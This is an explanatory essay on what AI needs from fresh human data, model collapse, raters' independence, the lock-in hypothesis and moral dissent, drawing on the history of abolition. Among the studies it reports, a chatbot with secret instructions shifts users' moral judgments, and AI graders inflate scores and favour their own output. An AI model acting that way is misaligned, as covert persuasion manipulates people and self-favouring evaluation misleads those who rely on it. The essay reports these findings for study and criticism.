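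Open-ended research is harder still, because the standard of success is uncertain. An AI can correctly run an experiment that wasn't worth running. Youngblood and colleagues describe a study in which people and AI systems took turns improving computer code. AI systems that rated the results gave inflated scores, preferred their own output, and couldn't tell work guided by people from work guided by machines. However, replacing a human selector with an AI did no harm as long as a person still wrote the instructions. Newer systems may be better judges, but an AI's approval of its own research isn't an independent check like the one Lean provides.

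Other knowledge depends on facts that nobody has recorded. A nurse may know that a patient says she is fine whenever her son is in the room, and a farmer may know which corner of a field floods first. Such facts aren't necessarily hard to collect, and a sensor could detect the flood. But collecting thousands of them may cost more than it is worth, so AI will often learn them only if people notice them and pass them on.

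### When people are what there is to learn about

An AI can check a proof without people's help, but it needs their help to find out whether they like a new park. It can predict their opinion from what they liked before, but only people can show whether the prediction is right. This kind of exploration doesn't always take much effort from them. For example, a website can run an experiment by showing visitors two designs and recording which they prefer, and the visitors may not notice.

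People's immediate choices can still be a poor guide to what they will value later. Youngblood and colleagues cite an analysis of 130,882 chains of images on Artbreeder, a website where people modify one another's AI-generated pictures. Users tended to build on simpler and less original images, although more original ones led to more popular results. A system that learned only from users' immediate choices would therefore have steered them away from images they would have liked more.

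An AI's experiments can also produce circular evidence. If an AI recommends a film to millions of people and many watch it, the result reflects both their taste and the AI's influence. The AI could separate the two by choosing some recommendations at random or by observing people who receive none. Moral questions are even harder, because people can come to think that what they wanted was wrong.

### Many copies of a few systems

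In Go and in mathematics, one AI system can make an enormous number of attempts, but extra attempts help less if they all fail for the same reason. Suppose each approach to a problem independently has a 10% chance of success. If 20 people each try a different approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%. If 20 copies of an AI try only four different approaches between them, the chance is 34%.

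Astra's repeated attempts on the Erdős problems show some of this clustering. On the five problems it solved, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, including all six on one problem and all four on another. Epoch AI reports that all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. Human results would cluster too, because some problems are harder than others. But the pattern suggests that running the same system a few more times is a weak substitute for trying a different method or a more capable system.

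Inventions made with AI can lose variety just as AI-assisted stories do. In an experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, people invented toys from a brick and a fan. Every unaided idea was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle." Other research found that each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a tool that didn't use AI, but the group's ideas as a whole became more alike. In that case, variety fell because many people drew on the same source, not because the source could produce only a few ideas.

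Using several different systems can help AI explore more broadly, as can adding random variation or telling the systems to search in different directions. In one experiment, where stories were passed through networks of writers, combining different AI models brought some of this benefit. All-AI networks produced the most varied stories at first, but networks that mixed people and AI overtook them. The AI systems kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved enough for later writers to develop. In another experiment, AI systems working alone settled on a single strategy in 99% of rounds, while people searched more broadly.

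Most of these tasks are short and have no correct answer, so we can't assume that AI would search a laboratory problem as narrowly. Go programs found strategies that human players had missed for centuries.

### Testing whether AI can take over

The fairest test would use a change that nobody has investigated yet, such as a new version of a popular programming tool. Researchers could give one AI system the software to experiment with, but withhold everything that people write about the new version. A second system would get the software as well as people's bug reports and explanations. If the first system did as well as the second on new problems, human reports would add little that AI couldn't find out alone.

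The researchers would need to take the problems from programmers' work, including some that nobody anticipated, and check the answers with tests that neither system had written. They would also need to count failed attempts and repeat the comparison over several releases, since one success could depend on methods that people had worked out for earlier versions. An AI that passed would have shown that it can replace human exploration of that tool. For a comparable test in medicine, researchers would have to wait for a new disease or treatment and follow patients long enough to see who recovered.

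## What future AI models need from fresh human data and judgment

An AI system that can't run a test itself has to learn the result from people. Developers bring people's findings into new models mainly by collecting public text from the web, paying experts to write good answers, paying people to rate a model's answers, and keeping logs of users' conversations.

### Public text

The web is the largest source of training text, and AI writes a growing share of it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. They estimate that 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. That figure grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

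The trend in AI writing on the web is more certain than its share of pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, but found significant signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages, compared with Visokay and colleagues' 33%. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' errors, which may explain part of the gap. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center, which published their analysis.

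AI text is least common on the most linked-to sites (12% of pages) and most common on the least linked-to ones (28%). Developers could avoid much of it by favouring well-linked sites. But the least linked-to sites include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a French roofing contractor, who may know things that nobody else has written down.

The share of web text written by AI also doesn't measure how much new information the web contains. A roofer may use a chatbot to write up a real discovery, and someone writing without one may only repeat an old article. The fall in questions on sites such as Stack Overflow could matter more for new models than the rise in AI text.

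### Experts, raters and conversation logs

Experts write answers for a model to imitate, and raters compare models' answers. *Feeding the machine* describes how a second model learns to predict these ratings and rewards the chatbot for answers that people would probably like. As chatbots improve, the work requires more expertise. For example, judging medical advice takes medical training.

Mercor, which supplies such workers to AI developers, said in 2025 that it managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them more than $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider. That averages about $50 a day each, so many probably work only a few hours daily. The figures don't cover how often contractors use AI. If an expert drafts an answer with a chatbot, the next model learns partly from what an earlier model could already do.

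Conversation logs grow as people rely more on AI. Future models can learn from them what users found out, but when a user accepts a wrong answer, the conversation may look like a success. The AI also writes part of every conversation, so a larger log doesn't necessarily contain more human findings.

### Why old human data isn't enough

Early research on model collapse suggested that AI text could ruin the models that train on it. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The models got worse, and rare material disappears first in such chains. Suppose one passage in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns only from 1,000 passages written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of them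 mentions the disease, in which case no later model can learn about it.

Keeping the original human data largely prevents this. In the same study, quality fell only slightly when each generation also trained on 10% of the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) conclude that adding generated data to the original data, instead of replacing it, prevents collapse rather than just delaying it.

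*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict them, since it finds that mixing in generated data generally still does harm. But it keeps the total amount of data fixed, so each generated example replaces a real one. A model trained partly on generated data can also be worse than one trained only on human data without getting worse indefinitely. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in the literature. They argue that developers can readily avoid several of the most dramatic scenarios, but that the loss of rare material is a real threat.

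These studies mostly test whether a model still matches the original data. Shumailov and colleagues point out that collapse can happen even if the underlying data never change. But a model that avoids collapse can still be wrong because the world has changed. If 5% of facts changed each year, a model that perfectly preserved what people knew in 2022 would be right about 81% of those facts in 2026 and 54% in 2034. Old data can keep a model from forgetting which mushrooms were safe, but they can't show that a poisonous lookalike has since arrived.

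New discoveries are also easy to lose because few sources mention them at first. The first report of a drug's side effect may be one page among thousands that describe the drug as safe.

Theories of how people pass on language help explain what survives when a model trains on its own output. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares this training to a chain of people who each learn a language from the previous person. Such chains tend to drop unusual forms. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained two language models on their own output for ten generations. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

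Guo and colleagues also tested passing only some of the text to the next generation. Keeping the 70% of passages that another model scored highest for answering questions, consistency and summarising stopped the models from expressing similar meanings in less consistent ways, but keeping a random 70% didn't. This resembles the difference between critical learners and Rogers' copiers, who copy at random. However, the filter scored only the text, whereas a critical learner finds out whether a behaviour works. A clear and consistent page about last year's tax rules could pass the filter despite being out of date.

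### When raters share their mistakes

Human ratings are useful partly because different people make different mistakes. One rater may favour an answer because it is long, another because it is polite, and averaging many ratings cancels out many of these errors. If the raters have all asked the same chatbot, they may share its mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

The number of independent raters that a group is worth is:

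n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors. If ρ is 0.2, 100 raters are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent raters. Hiring 1,000 would hardly help, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5.

If 45 of the 100 raters adopted the same AI's view and the other 55 judged independently, the average correlation would be 0.2, assuming errors of similar size. If only ten adopted it, the group would still be equivalent to about 53 independent raters. Agreement alone doesn't show that raters have lost their independence, since one answer may be better.

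Studies of crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, give very different estimates of AI use:

- Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used AI for a task that involved summarising text.
- In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found suspected AI use among fewer than 10% of survey participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, but more than 80% on Mechanical Turk.
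- In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of the Prolific workers surveyed in Germany in June 2026 said they used AI to write or choose answers.

The most direct evidence comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT for at least one submission, but they used it for only 1% of all submissions, and this share did not detectably rise. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Estimates of AI use can therefore differ widely depending on whether researchers count workers or submissions.

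The loss of independence would be tiny if AI influenced only 1% of ratings, but the share could be higher because most of these workers also used other AI services, which Sehgal and colleagues couldn't observe. Work for AI developers may also differ from the mostly academic studies on Prolific.

### Keeping ratings independent

Platforms and researchers can discourage AI use in several ways, but these work best on written answers. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants to avoid AI and suspected none of them of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the data worse. Prolific can also screen written answers for signs of AI, but its detector doesn't cover ratings, choices or exact answers. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved these types of answers.

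Workers who use AI also rarely lose pay for it. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies known to ban AI. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking workers across studies, which could identify the few who use AI most. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a video check that 98% of Prolific participants but only 17% of AI agents passed. This helps exclude automated participants, but a person who consults a chatbot can still pass.

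Another approach is to measure agreement between people that AI can't account for. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) found that, after controlling for one answer from a language model, people's labels for subjective material had more in common with each other than with another answer from the same model. Developers could use this test to look for raters who contribute something a model wouldn't. It might also help detect people who have absorbed a chatbot's views and repeat them without opening it, which keystroke records can't do.

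Sometimes the people collecting the ratings introduce AI themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label subjective material and gave some of them AI suggestions. The suggestions didn't make people faster, but they made them more confident and changed which labels they chose. Language models appeared to perform better when tested against the AI-assisted labels. A developer could mistake this for progress, although the labels had only shifted toward the AI's suggestions. Collecting people's own labels before showing them any suggestions would preserve an independent standard.

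### The lock-in hypothesis

If AI changes people's views and the next AI learns from those views, the influence may reinforce itself. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this could lead to lock-in, a lasting state in which one set of beliefs dominates and the alternatives fade.

In their model, everyone is trying to estimate the same fixed quantity and keeps making new, imperfect observations of it. An AI combines people's beliefs and reports the result. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own beliefs, so they count the same observations twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them. The group never reaches the truth if:

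(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI's report. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

Above this threshold, fresh observations can't prevent lock-in. Observations add the same amount of evidence each round, but the double-counted confidence grows exponentially, so new observations soon make almost no difference. A model can therefore receive plenty of new human data and still fail to correct an error.

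The condition may be harder to meet than it appears from the figure of 0.1, because the AI in this example adds up confidence from 100 people. If it averaged their beliefs and confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require people to give the AI's report more weight than its stated confidence justified. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI's own sources of knowledge could also counteract lock-in.

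They looked for early signs of it in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. Their main analysis measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in people's messages. This diversity fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to lower diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

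A downturn after an update doesn't show that feedback from users caused it. The new version might have been better at different tasks, which would change what people asked about. With only three updates, something else could also have changed around the same time. Qiu and colleagues don't know whether the WildChat conversations were used to train any later model, and assume only that they resemble ChatGPT use in general. Messages are an imperfect guide to beliefs, since a student can ask for help with ten essays on the same religious question without changing their mind.

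Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which AI companies are well placed to run. A company could give some users a model updated with recent user feedback and others a model updated without it. Months later, researchers could ask both groups for their opinions without a chatbot present and check whether opinions had become more alike in the first group than in the second.

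## Whether moral progress needs independent dissent

If AI locked a society into one set of moral views, as Qiu and colleagues fear, it would also preserve that society's moral mistakes. Past societies corrected some of their mistakes after a few people rejected what almost everyone around them believed. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known defence of the idea that moral change depends on such people.

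### Mill on dissent and experiments

Mill gives four reasons for not silencing an unpopular opinion. The opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply a part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if the accepted view is entirely true, people who never hear it challenged will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. Eventually they may forget what it means, so that it no longer affects what they do.

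Mill extends the argument from opinions to ways of living. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which ways of life are good, so he wants society to leave room for "experiments of living". This moral exploration also has a learning externality, because the person who lives unusually risks failure and disapproval while everyone else can learn from the result.

Mill worried about censorship and social pressure. A chatbot doesn't forbid anyone to disagree, but it could reduce dissent by giving people a reasonable answer before they have formed their own view. Mill's last two reasons apply even if that answer is correct. Someone who copies a sound moral view from an AI may not know why it is sound, and so may not notice a case where it doesn't hold.

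### What the opponents of slavery knew

In early eighteenth-century Europe, most people saw slavery much as they saw poverty, as an unwelcome fact of life. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how eccentric its few outright opponents seemed. Quakers in Pennsylvania had denounced slavery in writing without reservation in 1688, though they also feared that slave labour would lower their own wages. In the 1730s another Quaker, Benjamin Lay, hid a bladder of red juice inside a Bible and stabbed the book in front of a meeting to condemn slave-owning.

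Enslaved people knew the most about slavery. In the Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), the philosopher discusses the slaveholders' claim that their slaves were better off than wage workers in the northern United States. But enslaved people kept escaping to the north, and there was no comparable movement of free workers south into slavery. Those who stayed enslaved broke tools and left plantations without permission. Anderson thinks moral rules are rules that everyone could agree to live under, so she counts each act of resistance as evidence that slavery did not meet that standard.

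Anderson (2015) doubts that argument alone would have been enough, because appeals to principles such as the Golden Rule largely failed to overcome the moral biases of people living in a racist and unequal society. Even opponents of slavery shared some of these biases. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately but would have kept most slaves in bondage for decades to protect the economy and their owners' fortunes. After abolition, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States contested the terms on which they would work. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson argues that they gained more freedom this way than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

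Ryrie's history supports her account in the American South, where defenders of slavery had the stronger biblical argument because the Bible regulates slavery and never condemns it as such. Britain's campaign against the slave trade fits it less well. Between 1787 and 1791 the campaign gathered about 1.5 million signatures from a population of roughly 12 million, and many supporters had rarely seen a black person. Most also had little to lose beyond cheap sugar and tobacco. Moral argument may therefore work better on people who don't profit from the practice, although the British campaign also relied on testimony from Africans.

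Resistance can't be the only route to moral progress, because animals and young children have gained legal protection without being able to organise a movement. The philosopher Kitcher (2022) also allows for victims who don't protest. Drawing on abolition, the expansion of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love, he distinguishes exclusion, in which people complain and are ignored, from false consciousness. In the second case, the oppressed don't complain because they have adopted society's judgments. Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* describes his remedy as a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. He thinks past progress was mostly slower than it needed to be.

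Abolition might also not have happened at all. Mill expected people to keep rediscovering a suppressed truth until it appeared at a time when it could survive. But the historian Christopher Leslie Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting moral campaign against slavery existed anywhere before the British one of the 1700s, even though enslaved people had often revolted. If abolition had been inevitable, he argues, several societies should have produced such a campaign independently. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the British campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution. We can't rerun history to check this, but the Netherlands, which had almost no abolitionist movement, kept slavery until 1863. A society that loses its few dissenters could therefore wait a very long time for others to replace them.

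### What a model trained in 1750 would have advised

If a company in 1750 had trained a chatbot on everything printed in Europe and its colonies, and had paid educated Europeans to rate its answers, the chatbot would probably have called slavery regrettable but unavoidable when asked whether owning slaves was wrong. It would probably also have advised owners to be kind and to let missionaries preach.

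In 1742 Jacobus Capitein, an African-born minister who had once been a slave, published a book arguing that Christian freedom was spiritual, not bodily. It went through five editions within a year. Ryrie explains that slaveholders were keeping missionaries away because they feared that converts would have to be freed, and Capitein hoped to reassure them. Someone who asked for an African's opinion might therefore have received a defence of slavery. Capitein's argument survived in print, while millions of people with a different view were never published.

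The chatbot could still have done better than the majority. The Quaker protest of 1688 wasn't printed until the nineteenth century, but Lay had published his book against slave-keeping in 1737, in Philadelphia. If trained on that book, the chatbot could have presented the case against slavery to anyone who asked. If it reasoned well, it might also have drawn Anderson's conclusion from the notices about runaways in newspapers, even though the owners who placed them did not. But it couldn't have known what nobody had yet written down. Philip Quaque, an African clergyman whose reports later informed British abolitionists, was still a boy. The public first learned in 1783 that the crew of the slave ship *Zong* had drowned 131 people in the hope of an insurance payment.

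Researchers have trained language models on old text, and these models repeat its prejudices. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger, more capable model imitated a population study and invented the numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews in one line and 82,000 in the whole province a few lines later. Its prejudice was harder to recognise because it looked like analysis. However, this was a single, deliberately chosen prompt, and the same model wrote a birth notice when given a neutral one.

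These models are far less capable than today's chatbots, so they can't show how well a strong reasoner would have done with the same text. Prompting a modern chatbot to answer as if it were from the period is no substitute, because *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found no evidence that such prompting gives convincing results. Period models also don't represent the whole population. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* found that the characters taken on by Talkie, a model trained on English text from before 1930, are often physicians, journalists or gentlemen.

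### Why wrong moral answers are hard to reject

In Rogers' model, someone who gets the answer wrong has a lower payoff. But slaveholders who were wrong about slavery got richer, while other people suffered. This is a serious obstacle for critical learners, who judge what they have copied by its results. They can tell that a mushroom is poisonous when it makes them sick, but a bad moral rule may work very well for most of the people who follow it.

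We can adapt the earlier formulas to see how much this matters. Suppose there is a right moral rule and it never changes. People in each generation copy a rule from the previous one, and some of them reject it. Let u be the chance of rejecting a wrong rule, r the chance of rejecting a right one, and p the chance that someone who rejects a rule then finds the right one. The share of people who follow the right rule, q, stops changing when as many people gain it as lose it:

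(1 − q)·u·p = q·r·(1 − p), which gives q = u·p / (u·p + r·(1 − p))

The table uses p = 0.5, so a person working out the rule alone would be right half the time. In the first row, a wrong rule harms 10% of people. They always reject it, but nobody else listens to them. In the third row, half of the others believe them.

| Wrong rules rejected (u) | Right rules rejected (r) | People who are right in the long run |
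|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 55% | 10% | 85% |
| 10% | 55% | 15% |

If people never abandon a right rule, even a small minority of dissenters eventually leads everyone to adopt it, but removing half of the error takes about 14 generations. If people reject right and wrong rules equally often, their judgment carries no information and copying does no better than learning alone. The last row describes a society in which most people lose by following the right rule, as slaveholders did by giving up slaves, so they reject it more readily than the wrong one. The difference between the second and third rows comes from listening to the people harmed.

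An AI that made people more willing to accept the rules they inherited would lower both u and r. If it halved both, the long-run share would stay the same, but society would take roughly twice as long to reach it. If it weakened complaints about bad rules more than attacks on good ones, people would end up wrong more often. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody can measure u or r without first agreeing on which rules are right.

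AI developers have the same difficulty. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give ethical advice from a medical ethicist's verdicts on sample cases. The program needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and its advice could at best approximate the opinion of the person who trained it.

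### Moral truth, solved problems or mere change

The formula assumes that some moral rules are right whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, human dissent is one way of finding them, and an AI might find them by reasoning, as it finds mathematical proofs. But moral philosophy has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean to verify the result. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that hopes of using AI to improve people's morals rest on the unproven assumption that moral expertise exists and machines can have it.

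Kitcher thinks of moral progress as progress "from" a problem, in which people overcome what is wrong with their present situation rather than approach a final truth. According to Fuerstein in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi similarly treats progress as learning and problem-solving. On such views AI has much less chance of replacing people, since people's complaints help to define the problem and their acceptance is part of the solution. An AI might help with false consciousness by asking about harms that nobody has complained of, unless it has absorbed the same assumptions from its training text.

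*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) examines the stronger possibility that using a good moral method is itself progress. If so, a society that adopted an AI's correct verdict would miss part of what makes moral change valuable, even if its laws ended up the same.

A sceptic may answer that morals only change, and that people call the change progress when it leads to their own views. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, tries to avoid this circularity by judging the process of change. If a society reached its new rules by reducing bias and trying out alternatives, she thinks we have reason to believe the rules are better. The sceptic can reply that this only moves the disagreement to which processes are good. If the sceptic is right, there is no moral knowledge for a decline in dissent to destroy. People could still object to the decline because they want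 a say in how their society changes, or don't want a few companies to have so much influence over it.

### Whether people defer to AI on moral questions

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Its advice influenced participants' judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) found in two studies with 1,925 participants that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions.

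AI seems to be more persuasive when it gives reasons. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. The 165 participants faced moral dilemmas and saw answers that contradicted accepted moral norms. An AI that explained its answers influenced them about as much as a human majority did. Dissent is hard partly because it means standing alone against a crowd, and in this study a single chatbot that explained its answers created similar pressure.

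People also tend to think well of AI's moral advice. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by people on almost every measure. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column. Such ratings measure how good advice seems to readers who may share its blind spots, so readers in 1750 might also have rated the imaginary chatbot highly.

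A chatbot's influence on people's moral judgments can last at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then to discuss some of them with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts discussed with a neutral chatbot barely changed.

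This evidence concerns deliberate persuasion, not ordinary advice. The chatbot also always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something twice. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule this explanation out, but a larger study in which the chatbot also argued away from the middle would be more convincing.

### Whether the range of moral views is shrinking

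People can defer to AI without becoming more alike. Suppose 70% of a population holds one moral view and 30% holds another, and a fifth of each group adopts whatever a chatbot recommends. If the chatbot always recommends the majority view, the minority shrinks to 24%. If its advice is inconsistent and it recommends each view half the time, the minority grows to 34%. Making a chatbot's moral advice more consistent could therefore reduce the variety of views in society, even if it makes the advice more reliable for each user.

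An AI system's leanings can matter a great deal when many people use it. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* notes that users send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day and warns that it could systematically affect society's morality. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that models which erase unusual perspectives harm minorities first and eventually everyone, because we all lose alternatives we might have used to interpret our lives. In one of its examples, a model begins a sentence with a nurse "and his partner" and then sometimes changes the story to make the nurse a woman.

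AI might also change which motives survive. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models an evolving population in which some people are willing to cooperate if others do, and moral AI stops its users from acting selfishly. Cooperation becomes safer at first, but selfish people gain more from this, so their share of the population grows, and eventually nobody wants the AI. If people can refuse to deal with one another, this decline is no longer inevitable. Dissent may depend on similar motives, since a boycott works only if enough people accept a personal loss for a shared cause.

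None of this shows that moral views across a society have already narrowed. The experiments measure how individuals respond to particular advice, and the other two works are an argument and a theoretical model. Qiu and colleagues found mixed results in WildChat, a collection of conversations, even on whether the topics people raised had narrowed.

### How AI could help dissenters

AI could also have made the abolitionists' work easier. Quaque and Capitein could address Europeans in terms Europeans respected only because both men had received a rare European education. A chatbot can help almost anyone turn an experience into a clear complaint, translate it and find the relevant law. It might also have prompted Condorcet to explain why slaves' rights could wait but women's rights couldn't. Exposing an inconsistency doesn't settle how to resolve it, though, since he could have decided that women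 should wait too.

Making dissent easier does not always improve it. By the mid-nineteenth century, slaveholders in the American South were resisting a growing international consensus and claimed to be building a more Christian society than the free North. An AI would have helped them write their pamphlets too. Mill would answer that people understand their own position better if they have to refute such opponents, but this is little comfort to anyone who suffers while the argument continues. Dissent is also weaker evidence when it takes little effort. Anderson considers it significant when hundreds of thousands of people organise against a rule, partly because that takes effort, whereas one person could use AI to write a million letters.

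Experiments have begun to test AI as a critic or mediator:

- Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave groups an AI recommendation and a second AI that raised objections. When it argued against the recommendation, they found signs that groups judged better when to rely on AI.
- Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, had an AI draft statements for groups discussing political questions and revise them in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the successful ones included dissenting points while respecting the majority's position.
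- Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern chatbot and predict its moral judgments. People who met Talkie reflected more and became less inclined to believe that the past was more moral than the present. Talkie is also smaller and less fluent than the modern chatbot, so its age may not explain the whole difference.

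A devil's advocate that doesn't believe its own objections may be less useful than a real opponent. Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who believe them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. An AI's objections come from what people have already written, so they may also miss harms known only to the people affected.

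### Supporting dissent or absorbing it

Suppose a warehouse worker tells a chatbot that a new rule about breaks is unfair. The chatbot can help her state the objection in her own words and take it to colleagues or a manager, or it can help her feel calmer and plan her day around the rule. The second response may be kind, and it may be what she asked for. But if a thousand workers get that response, their objections never reach the managers and the rule stays. In Kitcher's terms, these workers suffer from exclusion, even though nobody deliberately ignored them.

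A mediator can absorb dissent more subtly. Participants in the study by Tessler and colleagues often moved towards a shared view. This is a success if they learned from one another, but a loss if a statement everyone could accept left out the minority's reason for objecting.

Researchers could test for the difference with a group game in which a rule for sharing the earnings secretly harms a few players. Some groups would have no AI, some a general assistant, and some an assistant that records each player's objections before offering help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) uses a similar design for writing, comparing people with no AI, one general assistant or two assistants with different roles. If an AI supports dissent, the harmed players should be more likely to share what they know with the others and get the rule changed. In other rounds, the rule would be fair and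 a few players would receive misleading evidence against it, to check that the AI didn't just help whoever complained. Afterwards, the researchers could remove the AI, introduce a new unfair rule and see whether anyone still objected.

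## How institutions could sustain original human work

A doctor who investigates an odd case and a worker who objects to an unfair rule both take on extra work or risk, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Institutions can reward people who explore, make exploring easier, help findings reach more people, or make it less tempting to rely on AI.

In Rogers' model, a reward for individual learning could raise the share of people who are right from 33% to 45%. In the original example, copying kept spreading beyond half the population because a copier earned 1.41 at that point and an individual learner only 1.30. If everyone pays a tax of about 0.055 to fund a payment of about 0.11 to each individual learner, both types earn about 1.35, and the population can stay evenly split between copiers and individual learners.

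A reward for investigating would also work in the medical example. When 30% of doctors kept investigating, their payoff was 0.64 and the other doctors' was 0.68. A levy of 0.012 on every doctor could fund a reward that closes this gap and leaves everyone at about 0.67, slightly above the level before AI.

Both calculations assume that whoever pays the reward can tell who is exploring. In practice, a funder sees a published page or a finished report, which may contain nothing new.

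### Payments for human text

AI companies already pay for some of the text they train on. Google reportedly agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year, and OpenAI $70 million, according to La Nación's *El desafío de Reddit*. The people who wrote the posts don't receive any of this money.

Sharing data-licensing revenue equally among a platform's users would hardly change what they do. Reddit's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $805 million, including $762 million from advertising, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook*. The other $43 million, which includes data licensing, comes to about 33 cents for each of Reddit's 130 million daily users. To affect how much effort people make, Reddit would have to give most of the money to the few who post something new.

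Licensing income isn't growing fast either. Reddit's non-advertising revenue was already $36 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Reddit, 2025). Its shares fell 21% after its results for the second quarter of 2026 included no new licensing deals, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

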